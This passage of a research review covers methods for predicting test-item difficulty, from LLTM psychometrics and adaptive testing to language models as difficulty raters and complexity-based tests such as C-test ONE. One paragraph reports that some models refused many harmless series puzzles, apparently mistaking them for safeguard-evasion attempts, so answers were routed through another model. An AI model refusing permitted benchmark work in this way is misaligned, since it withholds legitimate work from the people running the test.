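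### Combining several abilities

All of these models give each person a single ability. If an item draws on two, the analyst has to decide whether strength in one makes up for weakness in the other. A compensatory model adds the abilities together, usually with weights, before comparing the total with the item's difficulty. A non-compensatory model calculates a separate probability of success for each ability and multiplies them:

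P(correct) = P(success on component 1) × P(success on component 2) × …

If an item has two components, each of difficulty 0, one person might have abilities of 1 and 1, and another might have abilities of 3 and −1. In a compensatory model that adds the two abilities, both people have a total of 2 and a 0.88 chance of success. In the non-compensatory model, the first person's chance is 0.73 × 0.73, or 0.53, and the second person's is 0.95 × 0.27, or 0.26. Improving only on the first component can never raise the second person's chance above 0.27.

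Embretson and Yang (2006), in *Multicomponent Latent Trait Models for Complex Tasks*, argue for multiplying the probabilities of success on each step when the steps of a task depend on one another. A reader who misunderstands a paragraph, for example, cannot make up for it by reasoning well. Embretson and Yang also describe a model that applies the LLTM to each component separately. For reading items, vocabulary and sentence structure predict how hard it is to understand the text, while the inference required and the amount of relevant text predict how hard it is to choose the answer. A designer could then write an item whose text is hard to understand but whose answer is easy to choose, or the reverse.

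A wrong answer doesn't show which step failed, so the components are difficult to tell apart in ordinary test data. Embretson solved this for verbal analogies by giving people parts of the task. They first saw an analogy without answer options and stated the rule behind it. Later they received the correct rule and only had to pick the answer that fitted.

Without such partial tasks, statistical fit may not identify the right model. *Partially-compensatory multi-dimensional IRT models* describes simulated answers from two models that allow only limited compensation. The compensatory model sometimes fitted those answers best, although the model that had generated them gave the most accurate probabilities of success.

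The choice also arises for AI systems. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) describes both forms for language models' ability to plan. In the multiplicative form, a plan would succeed only if several conditions all hold. The illustration by Zhou and colleagues is also non-compensatory, since the system fails because one of its four abilities falls short of the item's demand. A compensatory model could predict success on the same item, because it would let the system's other abilities offset that weakness.

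### Using predicted difficulties in an adaptive test

An adaptive test chooses each item based on the test-taker's earlier answers, so it needs a difficulty estimate for every item before it begins. Luo and Yang (2024), in *Efficiency of computerized adaptive testing with a cognitively designed item bank*, simulated the effect of predicting those difficulties from item features instead of calibrating each item on people's answers. Their bank had 300 items in 30 families, which covered every combination of three features. They set each item's difficulty to the value its features predicted plus a random residual, adjusting the residuals so that the features explained 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the variance in difficulty.

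Luo and Yang used the answers of 1,000 simulated test-takers to calibrate the item difficulties and to estimate the weights for predicting them. They then ran the adaptive test with each set of difficulties and repeated the whole procedure 50 times. With calibrated difficulties, the typical error in a person's estimated ability after 30 items was about 0.35. The table gives the error with predicted difficulties. Its last column shows how many more items the test needed with predicted difficulties than with calibrated ones to reduce the error to 0.40, calculated from a curve that Luo and Yang fitted to their results.

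| Variance explained by features | Error after 30 items | Extra items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.446 | 19 |
| 70% | 0.418 | 11 |
| 80% | 0.392 | 6 |
| 90% | 0.367 | 2 |

At 90%, the residuals had a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as in the number series example. Errors of this size can leave a single prediction anywhere between 0.41 and 0.83, but an adaptive test needs only about two extra items to compensate, because errors on different items partly cancel out.

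The simulation probably overstates how well features predict difficulty. Luo and Yang drew each residual independently, and their family means followed the additive formula exactly. As a result, estimating each family's difficulty separately gave an error of 0.431 in the 60% condition, hardly better than the 0.446 from using the features. But in the figure analogies, families with identical features differed a lot. If a formula is wrong about a whole family, the errors on its items all point the same way and do not cancel. However, Luo and Yang also report consistent results from a real bank of mental rotation items. Their method needs one large trial to estimate the weights, so it saves effort only on items the designer generates afterwards.

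### What a good fit proves

Because the likelihood-ratio test rejects nearly every LLTM, researchers usually judge a theory by the correlation between predicted and Rasch difficulties. There is no agreed threshold for a good correlation, and in a short test even a meaningless theory can produce a fairly high one. Baghaei and Hohensinn showed this by filling feature tables with random zeros and ones and fitting them to real answers from two English tests. The correlations averaged between 0.50 and 0.55.

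The ratio of features to items accounts for most of this. On average, features unrelated to difficulty explain a share of its variance roughly equal to the number of features divided by one less than the number of items. The reading test had 17 items and five features, so chance alone should explain about 5/16, or 31%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. With 300 items, the same five features would explain less than 2% by chance.

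Baghaei and Hohensinn propose that a theory's correlation should be higher than those of 95% of random tables. A theory of the listening test, with six features and 23 items, passed with a correlation of 0.85. A theory of the reading test narrowly failed with 0.72. Passing is a modest achievement, though, because the listening theory's correlation barely fell when several mistakes were added. It still averaged 0.82 when between two and seven of the items were given the wrong rows of the table.

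Correlated features cause a different problem, which more items of the same kind will not solve. Suppose that every series in a test has either no extra rules and no dependencies, or two extra rules and one dependency, and that the second group is 2.4 units harder. Weights of 0.9 per extra rule and 0.6 per dependency fit this difference exactly, but so do weights of 1.2 and 0. For a series with one dependency and no extra rules, the first set of weights predicts a difficulty of −1.4 and the second predicts −2.0. The designer can find out which prediction is better by testing such series.

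Two different theories can make identical predictions for every possible item. Suppose a rival theorist counts rules and dependencies together as "things to keep in mind", gives each a weight of 0.9, and subtracts 0.3 for each dependency. A dependency again adds 0.6, so no set of answers could favour either theory, even though dependencies add a burden of their own in one theory and are easier to keep in mind than rules in the other.

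Loe and colleagues came close to this situation with real data when they compared their five operations with an older theory that divides solving a number series into four stages. The two sets of predicted difficulties correlated at 0.98. The new theory fitted significantly better, but the comparison used the plain LLTM, which tends to exaggerate significance. When theories predict such similar difficulties, researchers need other evidence about how people solve the items, such as the spoken reasoning and eye movements that Carpenter and colleagues recorded.

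## How well the predictions hold for people

Predictions of difficulty have been most accurate for abstract puzzles, where people need little knowledge beyond what the item shows. They have been less accurate for school mathematics and much less accurate for exam questions about specialist knowledge.

### Reasoning puzzles

Loe and colleagues built their number series generator around five mental operations: recognising a single orderly series, separating two interleaved ones, grouping numbers into clusters, applying a fixed step, and following a step that changes. They combined these into 13 templates and tested 11. One template produces series such as 2, 5, 8, 11, 89, in which each number seems to be 3 more than the last until 89 breaks the pattern. The solver has to regroup the numbers into pairs (2 and 5, 8 and 11) and complete the last pair with 92. People who did well on the series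 also tended to do well on a 16-item reasoning test, particularly on its letter and number series.

The researchers picked the items by hand from a larger generated pool, so the trial doesn't show how well unselected items would behave. They also expected the choice of arithmetic operation to make little difference, and did not control it. They treated 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 3, 21, 147, 1029, 7203 as equally hard because both apply a fixed step. Sun and colleagues, working on the same kind of puzzle, counted the type of operation as a radical, meaning a feature that affects difficulty.

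In *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Evaluate the Two-Process Theory of Matrix Reasoning*, Preuß and Preckel (2025) separated the effect of a matrix problem's rules from the effect of its design. Their data came from 633 people aged 13 to 58, recruited through schools and clubs for the intellectually gifted. Preckel had built the test's 26 four-by-four matrices from five types of rule and four design features, such as whether figures overlap or merge and whether one figure follows several rules at once. For the 18 items that fitted the Rasch model, an LLTM's predicted difficulties correlated at 0.91 with the Rasch difficulties, so the nine features explained 83% of the variance. The weights came from people who took the test on paper, but the predictions were almost as accurate for people who took it online, with a correlation of 0.89.

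These figures probably overstate how well the features would predict new items. With nine features and 18 items, even meaningless features would explain about 53% (9/17) of the variance by chance. The standard correction for this lowers the 83% to a little over 60%. The online group's results can't show how well the features predict new items, because that group answered the same 18 items.

In Preckel's test, overlapping and merging figures had by far the largest weight of the nine features. In Embretson's matrix problems, display mattered much less than the rules did, and merged figures had a negative weight. The results differ possibly because Preckel gave everyone a booklet explaining all the rules and design features before the test, which may have made the rules easier to find. The participants' unusually high ability may also have contributed. A designer who had applied Embretson's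 weights to Preckel's test would have badly misjudged its most important feature.

Preuß and Preckel also tested whether difficulties add up, as the LLTM assumes. The account by Carpenter and colleagues implies that anyone who misses a single rule fails the whole item, so the chances of success on each part should multiply. A model that multiplies them explained only 49% of the variance. Preuß and Preckel suggest that people who miss a rule can still use the others to eliminate wrong options. However, the multiplicative method was unstable, ranking overlapping and merging as the hardest of the nine features in one version and the easiest in another. The comparison therefore supports the additive formula as a practical tool but is weak evidence against the theory.

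### School mathematics

Sonnleitner, Bernard and colleagues (2025) tried theory-based item generation in Luxembourg's national school tests (*Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation*). Teachers and psychologists wrote 48 templates, half for arithmetic and half for shapes and space, and used them to generate 612 items for Grades 1, 3 and 5. The items relied mostly on pictures because many pupils there speak another language at home. In total, 35,058 pupils took the main tests, and about 22,400 of them also answered a booklet of generated items.

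In one Grade 1 template, children put objects in order of size. The designers expected descending order to be harder, because children tend to associate larger objects with larger numbers, and it did prove harder. They expected the choice of objects to make no difference.

The researchers then checked whether items with the same features could share a single difficulty without making the model fit significantly worse. On average across templates, 82% of the arithmetic items and 65% of the shape items could. The shape average overstates the result because it gives templates with only a few items the same weight as one with 48 items, all of which failed. When all items are weighted equally, the figures are 80% for arithmetic and 54% for shapes.

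The paper's percentages are shares of items, although it describes them as explained variance in difficulty. They therefore cannot be compared with the 77% that Sun and colleagues report for number series or the 83% for matrices. They also depend on sample size, and each booklet went to 365 to 818 pupils, too few to detect small differences between items. The researchers added two arithmetic features after seeing the answers, and they say the next step is to test the effects on newly generated items.

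The strongest influences on arithmetic difficulty included the size of the numbers, reversed order, carrying and borrowing. Number size mattered in Grade 1 and carrying in Grade 3, but neither had a significant effect in Grade 5, probably because the older pupils had practised these skills so much. A weight estimated from younger pupils would therefore be wrong for older ones.

Context had a surprisingly large effect on younger pupils. In arithmetic, changing the objects or setting, or removing the setting, affected difficulty in six of the seven templates that varied context in Grade 1, seven of eight in Grade 3, and two of eight in Grade 5. For shapes, the number fell from four of eight in Grade 1 to two of eight in Grade 5. Most of the effects came from one particular picture in one template, and the researchers found no theme that would have let them predict which pictures would matter.

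In eight arithmetic templates and eight shape templates, the effect of context also depended on whether pupils had a migration background. The language they spoke at home made much less difference, which suggests that pupils struggled more with unfamiliar scenes than with unfamiliar words. But the researchers tested many combinations of features and groups, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

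Anderson, Sommerhoff and colleagues (2022), in *Developing learning progress monitoring tests using difficulty-generating item characteristics*, designed primary-school arithmetic items around three features. All three significantly affected difficulty, but together they explained only 20% of the variance in it.

### Predicting difficulty from the text of exam questions

Most exam questions do not come from a generator, so researchers have to predict difficulty from features of the text. This has worked poorly for medical questions. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) reviews earlier attempts on the USMLE, the licensing exam for doctors in the United States. Ha and colleagues (2019) combined several kinds of text features for 12,038 questions, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.32 with empirical difficulty, which explains about 10% of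 the variance. The best entry in a 2024 competition using questions from the same exam reached 0.27.

Reading and writing questions are more predictable. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* used 1,443 questions from a college admissions test, each labelled easy, medium or hard. It scored predictions with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Under this measure, calling a hard question easy counts as four times as large an error as calling it medium.

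ConvBERT, a small language model trained on about 1,000 of the questions, did best. On 217 questions it had not seen, it reached a weighted kappa of 0.625 and labelled 60% correctly, compared with the 35% that would be correct if every question were labelled easy. A simpler method based on measurements of the wording reached a kappa of 0.549, but with so few test questions the gap could easily be chance.

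Predictions can be much better when experts choose the features. Xiong and colleagues describe a study by Razavi and Powers (2026), who had a language model rate mathematics items on 20 such features and reading items on 13. A statistical model then predicted difficulty from the ratings. Across 5,170 items for pupils from kindergarten to fifth grade, correlations between predicted and actual difficulty reached 0.87. The wide age range may partly explain this result, since it is easy to tell a typical kindergarten item from a fifth-grade one.

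### Language models as judges of difficulty

Test developers can also ask a language model how hard a question is. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tried this with 21 model configurations on questions from four exams, giving the models the correct answers. The average rank correlation with difficulty for real students was 0.28, ranging from 0.13 for medical questions to 0.41 for mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. Models that were better at solving problems were not always better at estimating difficulty. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 averaged 0.34. The models' ratings also agreed more with one another than with the students' results, so averaging many models will not reliably remove the error.

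Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, found similar results on 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national exam for school leavers. The best of ten models reached a rank correlation of 0.37. All ten underestimated the questions' difficulty. On a ten-point scale, the smallest typical error for any model was 1.40, while giving every question the average rating would have produced an error of 1.19. The models were at a disadvantage because they read text descriptions instead of seeing the diagrams and photographs that accompanied 38% of the questions.

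Stronger models can severely underestimate difficulty. On the reading and writing questions, GPT-5 labelled 89% of the medium questions and 57% of the hard ones as easy, and labelled no question hard. GPT-5.4 had similar results. GPT-4.1, at its best setting, reached a weighted kappa of 0.578, close to that of the trained ConvBERT model.

But at default settings, GPT-5 still ranked questions by difficulty almost as well as GPT-4.1. Its rank correlation with real difficulty was 0.46, compared with 0.50 for GPT-4.1, although its weighted kappa was much lower (0.20 against 0.45). It mainly misjudged where easy ends and hard begins. A developer can correct this with a small set of questions of known difficulty. Brant and colleagues did so by adding a constant to each model's ratings, which reduced the error without changing the order.

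The newest models rank medical questions by difficulty better than older ones did. Xiong and colleagues tested 12 models on questions from the USMLE and from the PANCE, the certifying exam for physician assistants. Claude Opus 5 had the highest rank correlations, 0.44 on the USMLE and 0.49 on the PANCE. In the earlier study by Li and colleagues, GPT-5 reached 0.36 on the USMLE.

The researchers also asked Claude Opus 5 to describe what distinguished easy medical questions from hard ones, using 466 USMLE questions and 370 PANCE questions along with their measured difficulty. According to the resulting rules, a question is easy when every clue points to the same answer, and harder when a prominent clue is misleading or several options are defensible. The length of the question hardly matters.

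Giving these rules to the models did not help them rank new questions. The correlations for Claude Opus 5 stayed at 0.44 and 0.48, and the correlations for the other four commercial models fell on both exams. The rules did lead the models to use more of the scale, which often improved their agreement with broad bands of difficulty. Xiong and colleagues therefore see the rules mainly as hypotheses. An item writer could test one by adding a misleading clue to an existing question and giving each version to a different group of candidates.

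### Language models as simulated examinees

A developer can have language models answer the questions as if they were students, then estimate difficulty from the models' mistakes instead of asking for a rating. Capable models make too few mistakes for this to work well. Li and colleagues told models to answer as weak, average or strong students, but the instruction usually changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

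Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, got better results by telling the models what each simulated pupil could and could not do. Their test had 15 fraction subtraction problems, which 536 real pupils had already answered. The researchers divided the task into five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, and gave each simulated pupil a random combination of them. These profiles raised the rank correlation between the difficulties estimated from Gemini 3.0 Flash's answers and the real ones from 0.24 to 0.86.

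The correlation rose to 0.90 when the combinations of skills were as common among the simulated pupils as among the real ones. The researchers estimated how common each combination was from the real pupils' answers to the same problems, so the 0.90 is not a true prediction. The result with random profiles avoids this problem, but it uses only 15 items, and researchers have used the dataset they come from for decades, so the models' training data may include analyses of it. How well the method works also depends on the model. For Qwen 3.5 27B, random profiles lowered the correlation from 0.54 to 0.42.

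Some evidence suggests that simulation can work on a broader test. Zhou and colleagues cite a study by Acquaye and colleagues (2026) in which models played pupils at each of the four achievement levels of NAEP, the American national school assessment. The simulated answers recovered the order of difficulty of the test's mathematics questions with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82.

### What accuracy a test builder can expect

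The designer of a generated puzzle sets its features and can put almost everything the solver needs on the page. Preckel's booklet even taught people the rules beforehand. The difficulty of a knowledge question depends much more on what people have learned elsewhere. One PANCE question lists several conditions in a patient's history and asks which rules out a copper contraceptive coil. The answer is Wilson disease, which causes copper to build up in the body. A candidate who has never learned this cannot work it out from the case. If medical schools began to stress it, the question would become easier even though its wording stayed the same.

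Two differences in method exaggerate how much better difficulty predictions work for puzzles than for exam questions. Puzzle designers can produce both very easy and very hard items, which raises correlations, while exam boards tend to drop questions that almost everyone gets right or wrong. Puzzle studies also usually measure how well a formula fits the same items that were used to set its weights, whereas most exam studies tested their predictions on questions not used to build the predictor.

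The table gives rough estimates of how accurate a builder can expect predictions to be for new items. The last column converts each correlation into the chance of correctly picking the harder of two random items, assuming that predicted and real difficulties both follow a bell curve. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Items to predict | Likely correlation with real difficulty | Chance of naming the harder item |
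|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles from a generator already tried on similar people | 0.7 to 0.9 | 75% to 86% |
| Reading and writing questions, after training on about 1,000 questions from the same exam | about 0.6 | about 70% |
| Medical questions rated by a leading language model | 0.4 to 0.5 | 63% to 67% |
| A new kind of task | unknown | unknown |

Items produced by a generator do not always belong in the top row. Anderson and colleagues' arithmetic result corresponds to a correlation of only 0.45.

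None of these studies used weights from one kind of task to predict difficulty on another. Even similar tests can differ in what makes their items hard, as the two sets of matrix problems did. Claude Opus 5 also produced different rules for the two medical exams, with more emphasis on combining clues for the USMLE and on recalling isolated facts for the PANCE. A builder who moves to a new kind of task can use theory to decide which features to vary, but has to try a sample of items on people to learn how much each feature matters. It is worth leaving some of those items out when estimating the weights, to test how well the formula predicts items it was not fitted to.

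## Difficulty defined by the complexity of the solution

Algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures the length of the shortest computer program that can describe something, offers a way to calculate difficulty without first testing items on people or relying on a theory of how people think. An item's difficulty is defined by the length and running time of the shortest and fastest procedure that solves it.

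### From program length to search effort

The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it:

K(x) = length of the shortest program that outputs x

A million repetitions of "ab" have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a million random letters have high complexity because any program that prints them has to contain the letters themselves.

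No algorithm can calculate K for every sequence. Someone who finds a short program knows that K is at most that program's length, but usually cannot rule out a shorter one. K also ignores running time, so a tiny program that takes a century to print its first term still counts as simple. The computer scientist Leonid Levin dealt with both problems by adding the logarithm of the running time:

Kt(x) = smallest value of [program length + log₂(running time)] among programs that output x

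The logarithm makes Kt match the effort of a systematic search. A solver that doesn't know the rule behind a sequence can try programs, but it can't run the first to the end before starting the second, since the first may never stop. Levin's universal search therefore works in rounds. In round k, every program of length L gets 2^(k − L) steps, so shorter programs get more time. A program of length L that needs T steps finishes in round L + log₂T. If no program is the beginning of another, round k takes at most about 2^k steps, and all the rounds through round k take at most about twice as many.

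For example, suppose the shortest program for a sequence has 10 bits and runs for 64 steps. Its total is 10 + log₂ 64 = 16. Another program for the same sequence has 14 bits but runs for only 2 steps, so its total is 14 + log₂ 2 = 15. The search finds the longer program first, in round 15. K is 10, and Kt is 15 if no other program has a lower total. The search time doubles with each additional bit of Kt.

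Both measures depend on the machine that runs the programs. For K, changing the machine shifts the values by no more than a fixed amount, the length of an interpreter that lets one machine run the other's programs. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), a survey by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, notes that Kt has this property only if the machines can simulate each other in linear time. A machine that always takes eight times as long adds 3 bits to every program's time term, but one that takes the square of the time doubles that term. Even a fixed shift can matter a lot, because an interpreter may be much longer than any rule in a test.

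### The original C-test

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado based a test on Kt in 1998, and Hernández-Orallo wrote about the test again in 2000. In their C-test (C for comprehension), people continue series of letters. Programs in a very small programming language generate the series, and the designers find the simplest program for each series by searching the possible programs in order.

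A fair series question has only one sensible continuation. The C-test therefore requires each item to be unquestionable, meaning that no program of similar length fits the visible letters but continues differently. The designers reject the series a, b, b, c, c because two about equally simple rules fit it. Under one rule, the first letter appears once, the second twice, the third three times, and so on, so the next letter is c. Under the other, a appears once and every later letter twice, so the next letter is d. Showing a sixth letter would settle which rule is right. The series a, b, c, a is acceptable at a low difficulty because every short program that fits it continues with b.

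Several rules may fit an unquestionable item as long as they agree on the answer. The number series 2, 5, 7, 12, 19, which Sun and colleagues discarded, would qualify because both of its rules give 31 as the next term. The less complex rule would determine Kt, so the shortcut would lower the predicted difficulty without making the prediction wrong. According to *AI Evaluation* (2014), the conditions on the generated series also make the test less dependent on the choice of machine.

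People did worse on letter series as complexity rose. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, reports that people solved very few series from difficulty 8 upwards. Their results also correlated with their IQ scores. The findings were preliminary, but they are striking because nobody had fitted any weights to the answers. Letter series are a favourable case, though, because everyone who took the test knew the alphabet and needed little other knowledge.

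### A language model as the reference machine

The original method overestimates the difficulty of a series such as William I, William II, Henry I, which is easy for anyone who knows the kings and queens of England. A minimal machine contains no record of English history, so its program has to spell out every name, and the method therefore rates the series as very complex.

In October 2026, Hernández-Orallo addressed this problem with C-test ONE, a new version in which a language model replaces the minimal machine. A program is now a prompt in ordinary English, such as "the kings and queens of England", and the model runs it by writing out the series. The prompt's length in bits is the sum over its tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token's contribution depends on the probability the model assigns to it. A token with probability 1/8 adds 3 bits, because log₂8 = 3. Running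 time is the number of tokens the model produces, including its reasoning.

The solver has already seen part of the series, so the test calculates the cost of the prompt given the visible terms:

Kt = smallest value of [cost of the prompt given the visible terms + log₂(tokens produced)]

The measure counts only prompts that lead the reference model to the right continuation. If the model can continue the series without a hint, the prompt term is zero and only the time term remains.

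One item takes its terms in turn from three lists: Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week. It begins 1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday. The 13 visible terms include four tastes, and the next term is umami. The main reference model, the small open-weight Qwen3-14B, failed without a hint. It also failed with the hint "basic tastes", because it went back to sweet after the fourth taste. It succeeded with the hint "5 basic tastes". That hint contributes 31.6 bits and the 1,184 tokens the model produced add 10.2, so the item's Kt is 41.8 bits. Among twelve other models, the most common wrong answer also had sweet in place of umami.

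Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash invented the rules, wrote out the series, and wrote rival rules that fit the visible terms and then diverge. Some rivals just add an exception to a rule, such as "the odd numbers, except that the sixth term is 100". To stop these from disqualifying every item, a rival counts only if it takes no more bits to state than the best known rule plus an added exception, which takes 20.6 bits for Qwen3-14B. If a rival is short enough to count, the item shows more terms. This eliminates rivals that just list the visible terms, because a longer list takes more bits to state.

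Gemini produced 151 items, and rerunning the rule gave the same series for 107 of them. Of these, 71 were unquestionable, and 51 were certified, meaning that Qwen3-14B gave the correct continuation with at least one prompt.

### Items that stronger models fail

Certifying an item is much easier than solving it, because the examiner follows a rule that the examinee has to discover. One item names the snooker balls in order of value and attaches a number to each. The rule for term n multiplies n by the ball's value, squares the result, adds up the digits, adds n, reverses the digits, and halves the answer if it is even. The fourth ball is brown and worth 4. Multiplying 4 by 4 gives 16, whose square is 256. Its digits add up to 13, and adding 4 gives 17, which reverses to 71. Since 71 is odd, it is not halved, and the fourth term is brown 71.

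Qwen3-14B could follow this rule when given the full instructions, which gave the item a Kt of about 303 bits. The twelve examinees saw 60 terms and had to supply the next five. None of their 36 attempts was correct, although most continued the colours correctly.

The models tested ranged from two small open models to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The six strongest were GPT-5.6 Sol, three Claude models and two Gemini models. Each model had three attempts at every item, and an attempt counted as correct only if all five terms were right. The table shows how the models' success fell as Kt rose.

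| Kt in bits | Items | Success, all twelve models | Success, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

Across the 51 items, the rank correlation between Kt and success was −0.79, with a 95% interval from −0.87 to −0.67. For individual models, it ranged from −0.37 to −0.75. As in the original C-test, no weights came from the examinees' answers.

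The same data give each model an ability in bits, defined as the Kt at which its fitted chance of success is one half. Hernández-Orallo compared these abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall score that the research group Epoch AI estimates with item response theory. The rank correlation was 0.76 across the ten models with both scores. A scale built from a small model's probabilities therefore ordered these models similarly to one built from many systems' results.

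Anthropic's models refused many of the items, perhaps because cryptic series resemble attempts to get round safeguards. Hernández-Orallo used versions that pass refused requests to another model, which supplied about two fifths of the answers credited to Claude Fable 5.1. Fable's ability score therefore partly measures that other model. The correlation for all the examinees is more reliable, since it was −0.79 whether Hernández-Orallo counted the remaining non-answers as failures or left them out.

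GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest ability. Its fitted success rate drops to one third at 190 bits. The hardest certified item has a Kt of 380 bits, so the scale extends about 190 bits beyond that point, over a range where the best examinee mostly fails. Hernández-Orallo calls this range the supra-intelligence window.

The window contains only ten items, and its range above 303 bits depends on a single item. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of the ten on most attempts, and the 95% interval for that share runs from 3% to 56%, so the model's true success rate in the window could be above one third. Two of the ten items also look harder on the scale than they are, because Qwen3-14B needed prompts that spelled out lists such as the days of the week and the colours of the rainbow. The six strongest models solved these two items on 61% and 78% of attempts, while at most 19% of all attempts succeeded on each of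 the other eight. The experiment is good evidence that a weak model can certify items that much stronger models fail, but the size of the window remains very uncertain.

### Whether the running time matters

A simpler measure might have predicted success almost as well. Gemini received targets for how many pieces of knowledge each item's rule should use and how many transformations it should apply. The sum of these two numbers, which resembles Embretson's count of rules, has a correlation of −0.65 with success. The length of the shortest description of the whole series, as measured in bits, has a correlation of −0.69, and the number of characters in that description has a correlation of −0.70. Taking the visible terms into account strengthens the correlation to −0.78, and adding the running time brings it to −0.79.

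With 51 items, even the gap between −0.69 and −0.79 could be chance. The results support description length as a predictor of difficulty, but they provide almost no evidence about Levin's time term. That term grows so slowly that a run of a million tokens would add only 20 bits, fewer than the words "5 basic tastes" add. It could matter more on tasks that need very long computations.

### Errors in the estimates

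Every reported Kt comes from the best prompt that the researcher tried, so the true value may be lower. For example, one series reverses the name of each month, keeps three letters and adds a number, giving yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5. It was certified on Qwen3-14B with the prompt "Month names reversed", at 39.5 bits. The search did not include "Months reversed", which has a value of 38.0 bits and would quite possibly have worked. An error of 1.5 bits hardly matters, but the errors for the two items with long lists were much larger.

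Some items would be harder than expected from their Kt. A short rule can produce terms with no detectable pattern, for example if each term comes from a cryptographic hash, a function designed to be easy to compute and hard to reverse. If the Kt of such a series were 60 bits, a blind search could take more than a billion billion steps, but another series with the same Kt might be easy if its first few terms revealed the rule. Kt limits the effort of a search that ignores clues, but a good solver uses them, and some items contain more clues than others. C-test ONE avoids hashes only because its reference machine, Qwen3-14B, cannot compute them without tools and so never certifies such items. With a more capable reference machine, the test would need another safeguard.

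The check for rival rules also misses some of them. One item begins "1 mary, 2 had, 3 a, 4 little, 5 lamb". The intended rule goes back to "mary", but the examinees sensibly continued the nursery rhyme. Hernández-Orallo found three such items among the 51 after the models had taken the test. Excluding them strengthens the correlation from −0.79 to −0.84, but −0.79 is the fairer figure for a generator without manual correction.

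### Dependence on the reference machine

The series of reversed months has a Kt of 50 bits under Qwen3-14B, 114 under the smaller Qwen3-8B and 128 under Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Qwen3-14B needed only a three-word hint, while the other two models needed the complete rule. Each model also certified a different set of items. The correlation between Kt and success was −0.53 for the 32 items that Qwen3-8B certified and −0.72 for the 38 that Phi-4-reasoning certified.

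The ranking of the examinees was much more stable. Abilities calculated with the three machines had rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 with one another. This is reassuring if the goal is to compare models, but less so if it is to predict which items a particular model will fail.

A further experiment suggests that part of an item's difficulty is specific to the solver. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning each attempted the 28 items that both had certified. Qwen3-14B's success correlated at −0.51 with its own Kt values and at −0.33 with Phi's. Phi's success also correlated more strongly with its own values, but by a smaller margin. The two sets of values predicted the success of the other twelve models about equally well. The size of the effect is uncertain because the items were mostly easy and the experiment compared only one pair of machines.

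No people took C-test ONE. The human results for the original test do not carry over, because its series used only letters, and their difficulty was defined using a minimal machine. The new items draw on English-language and mostly Western knowledge, and their difficulty depends on what Qwen3-14B has learned. A person who has forgotten the periodic table may be unable to solve a series of chemical symbols that is easy for a language model. Each version of the test needs its own human trial before anyone can use Kt to predict people's scores.

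### SuperARC

Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026) treat knowledge as contamination in *SuperARC*. Their main test uses 100 short binary strings, which models are unlikely to have memorised. The researchers estimate a string's complexity from earlier runs of a very large number of small programs, counting a string as simple if many of the programs produce it. For longer strings, they combine the estimates for shorter pieces.

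The model must give a formula or program that reproduces the string. Correct answers are scored by how much they compress it. An answer that just prints the string gets one hundredth of the normal weight, and an answer that lists the positions of the 1s gets one tenth. GPT-4.5 gave such a list for all 100 strings. Its compression factor was 0.419, so it scored 0.419/10, or 0.042 out of 1, the highest of any language model. The paper's own method scores 1 by design.

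GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 scored 0 because all their answers were wrong. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models have become worse at this kind of reasoning. It seems more likely that the models misunderstood the request or that the scoring did not suit their answers. A model that can write working software can print a short string of bits, and printing the string may be the best answer when it has no pattern.

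In separate experiments with number sequences, models' formulas and programs became less accurate as complexity increased, which agrees with the C-tests. The binary test provides much weaker evidence about whether more complex strings are harder, because most models got either every string right or every string wrong.

The models did much better when the test included whole-number sequences. The researchers attributed this to memorised formulas and left these sequences out of the main score. Hernández-Orallo counts such knowledge as part of what a test should measure. He also criticises SuperARC for not requiring unquestionable continuations. This is a serious flaw when a model has to predict the next digit, but it matters less when the task is only to reproduce a string.

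### Tasks other than series

In a series, the rule that generates the item is also its solution, so one measure of complexity covers both. In other tasks, the two can differ in complexity. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) extends the idea behind the C-test to environments in which a system acts and receives rewards, and gives more complex environments less weight. Hernández-Orallo objects that a very complex environment can have a very simple solution. A maze may need a long description, for example, but a walker may get out by keeping one hand on the wall. On this view, difficulty should depend on the complexity of the simplest adequate strategy. Weighting by the environment's complexity also gives most of the credit to a few simple environments, whereas a test of ability should give harder tasks at least as much weight as easy ones.

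C-test ONE covers only series. Extending it to games or practical work would require a way to find successful strategies and measure their complexity, as well as an answer to check them against. A person who brings a new problem to a model usually does not have that answer, so they cannot use Kt to predict how hard the problem is, although test designers can use it to grade items. The prediction has to be based on features of the task that are visible before its solution is known.

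## Rating existing items for the abilities they demand

Zhou and colleagues try to predict success from a problem's text alone. In their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a language model reads each item and rates how much it requires each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. They posted the paper in March 2025, and *Nature* published it in April 2026.

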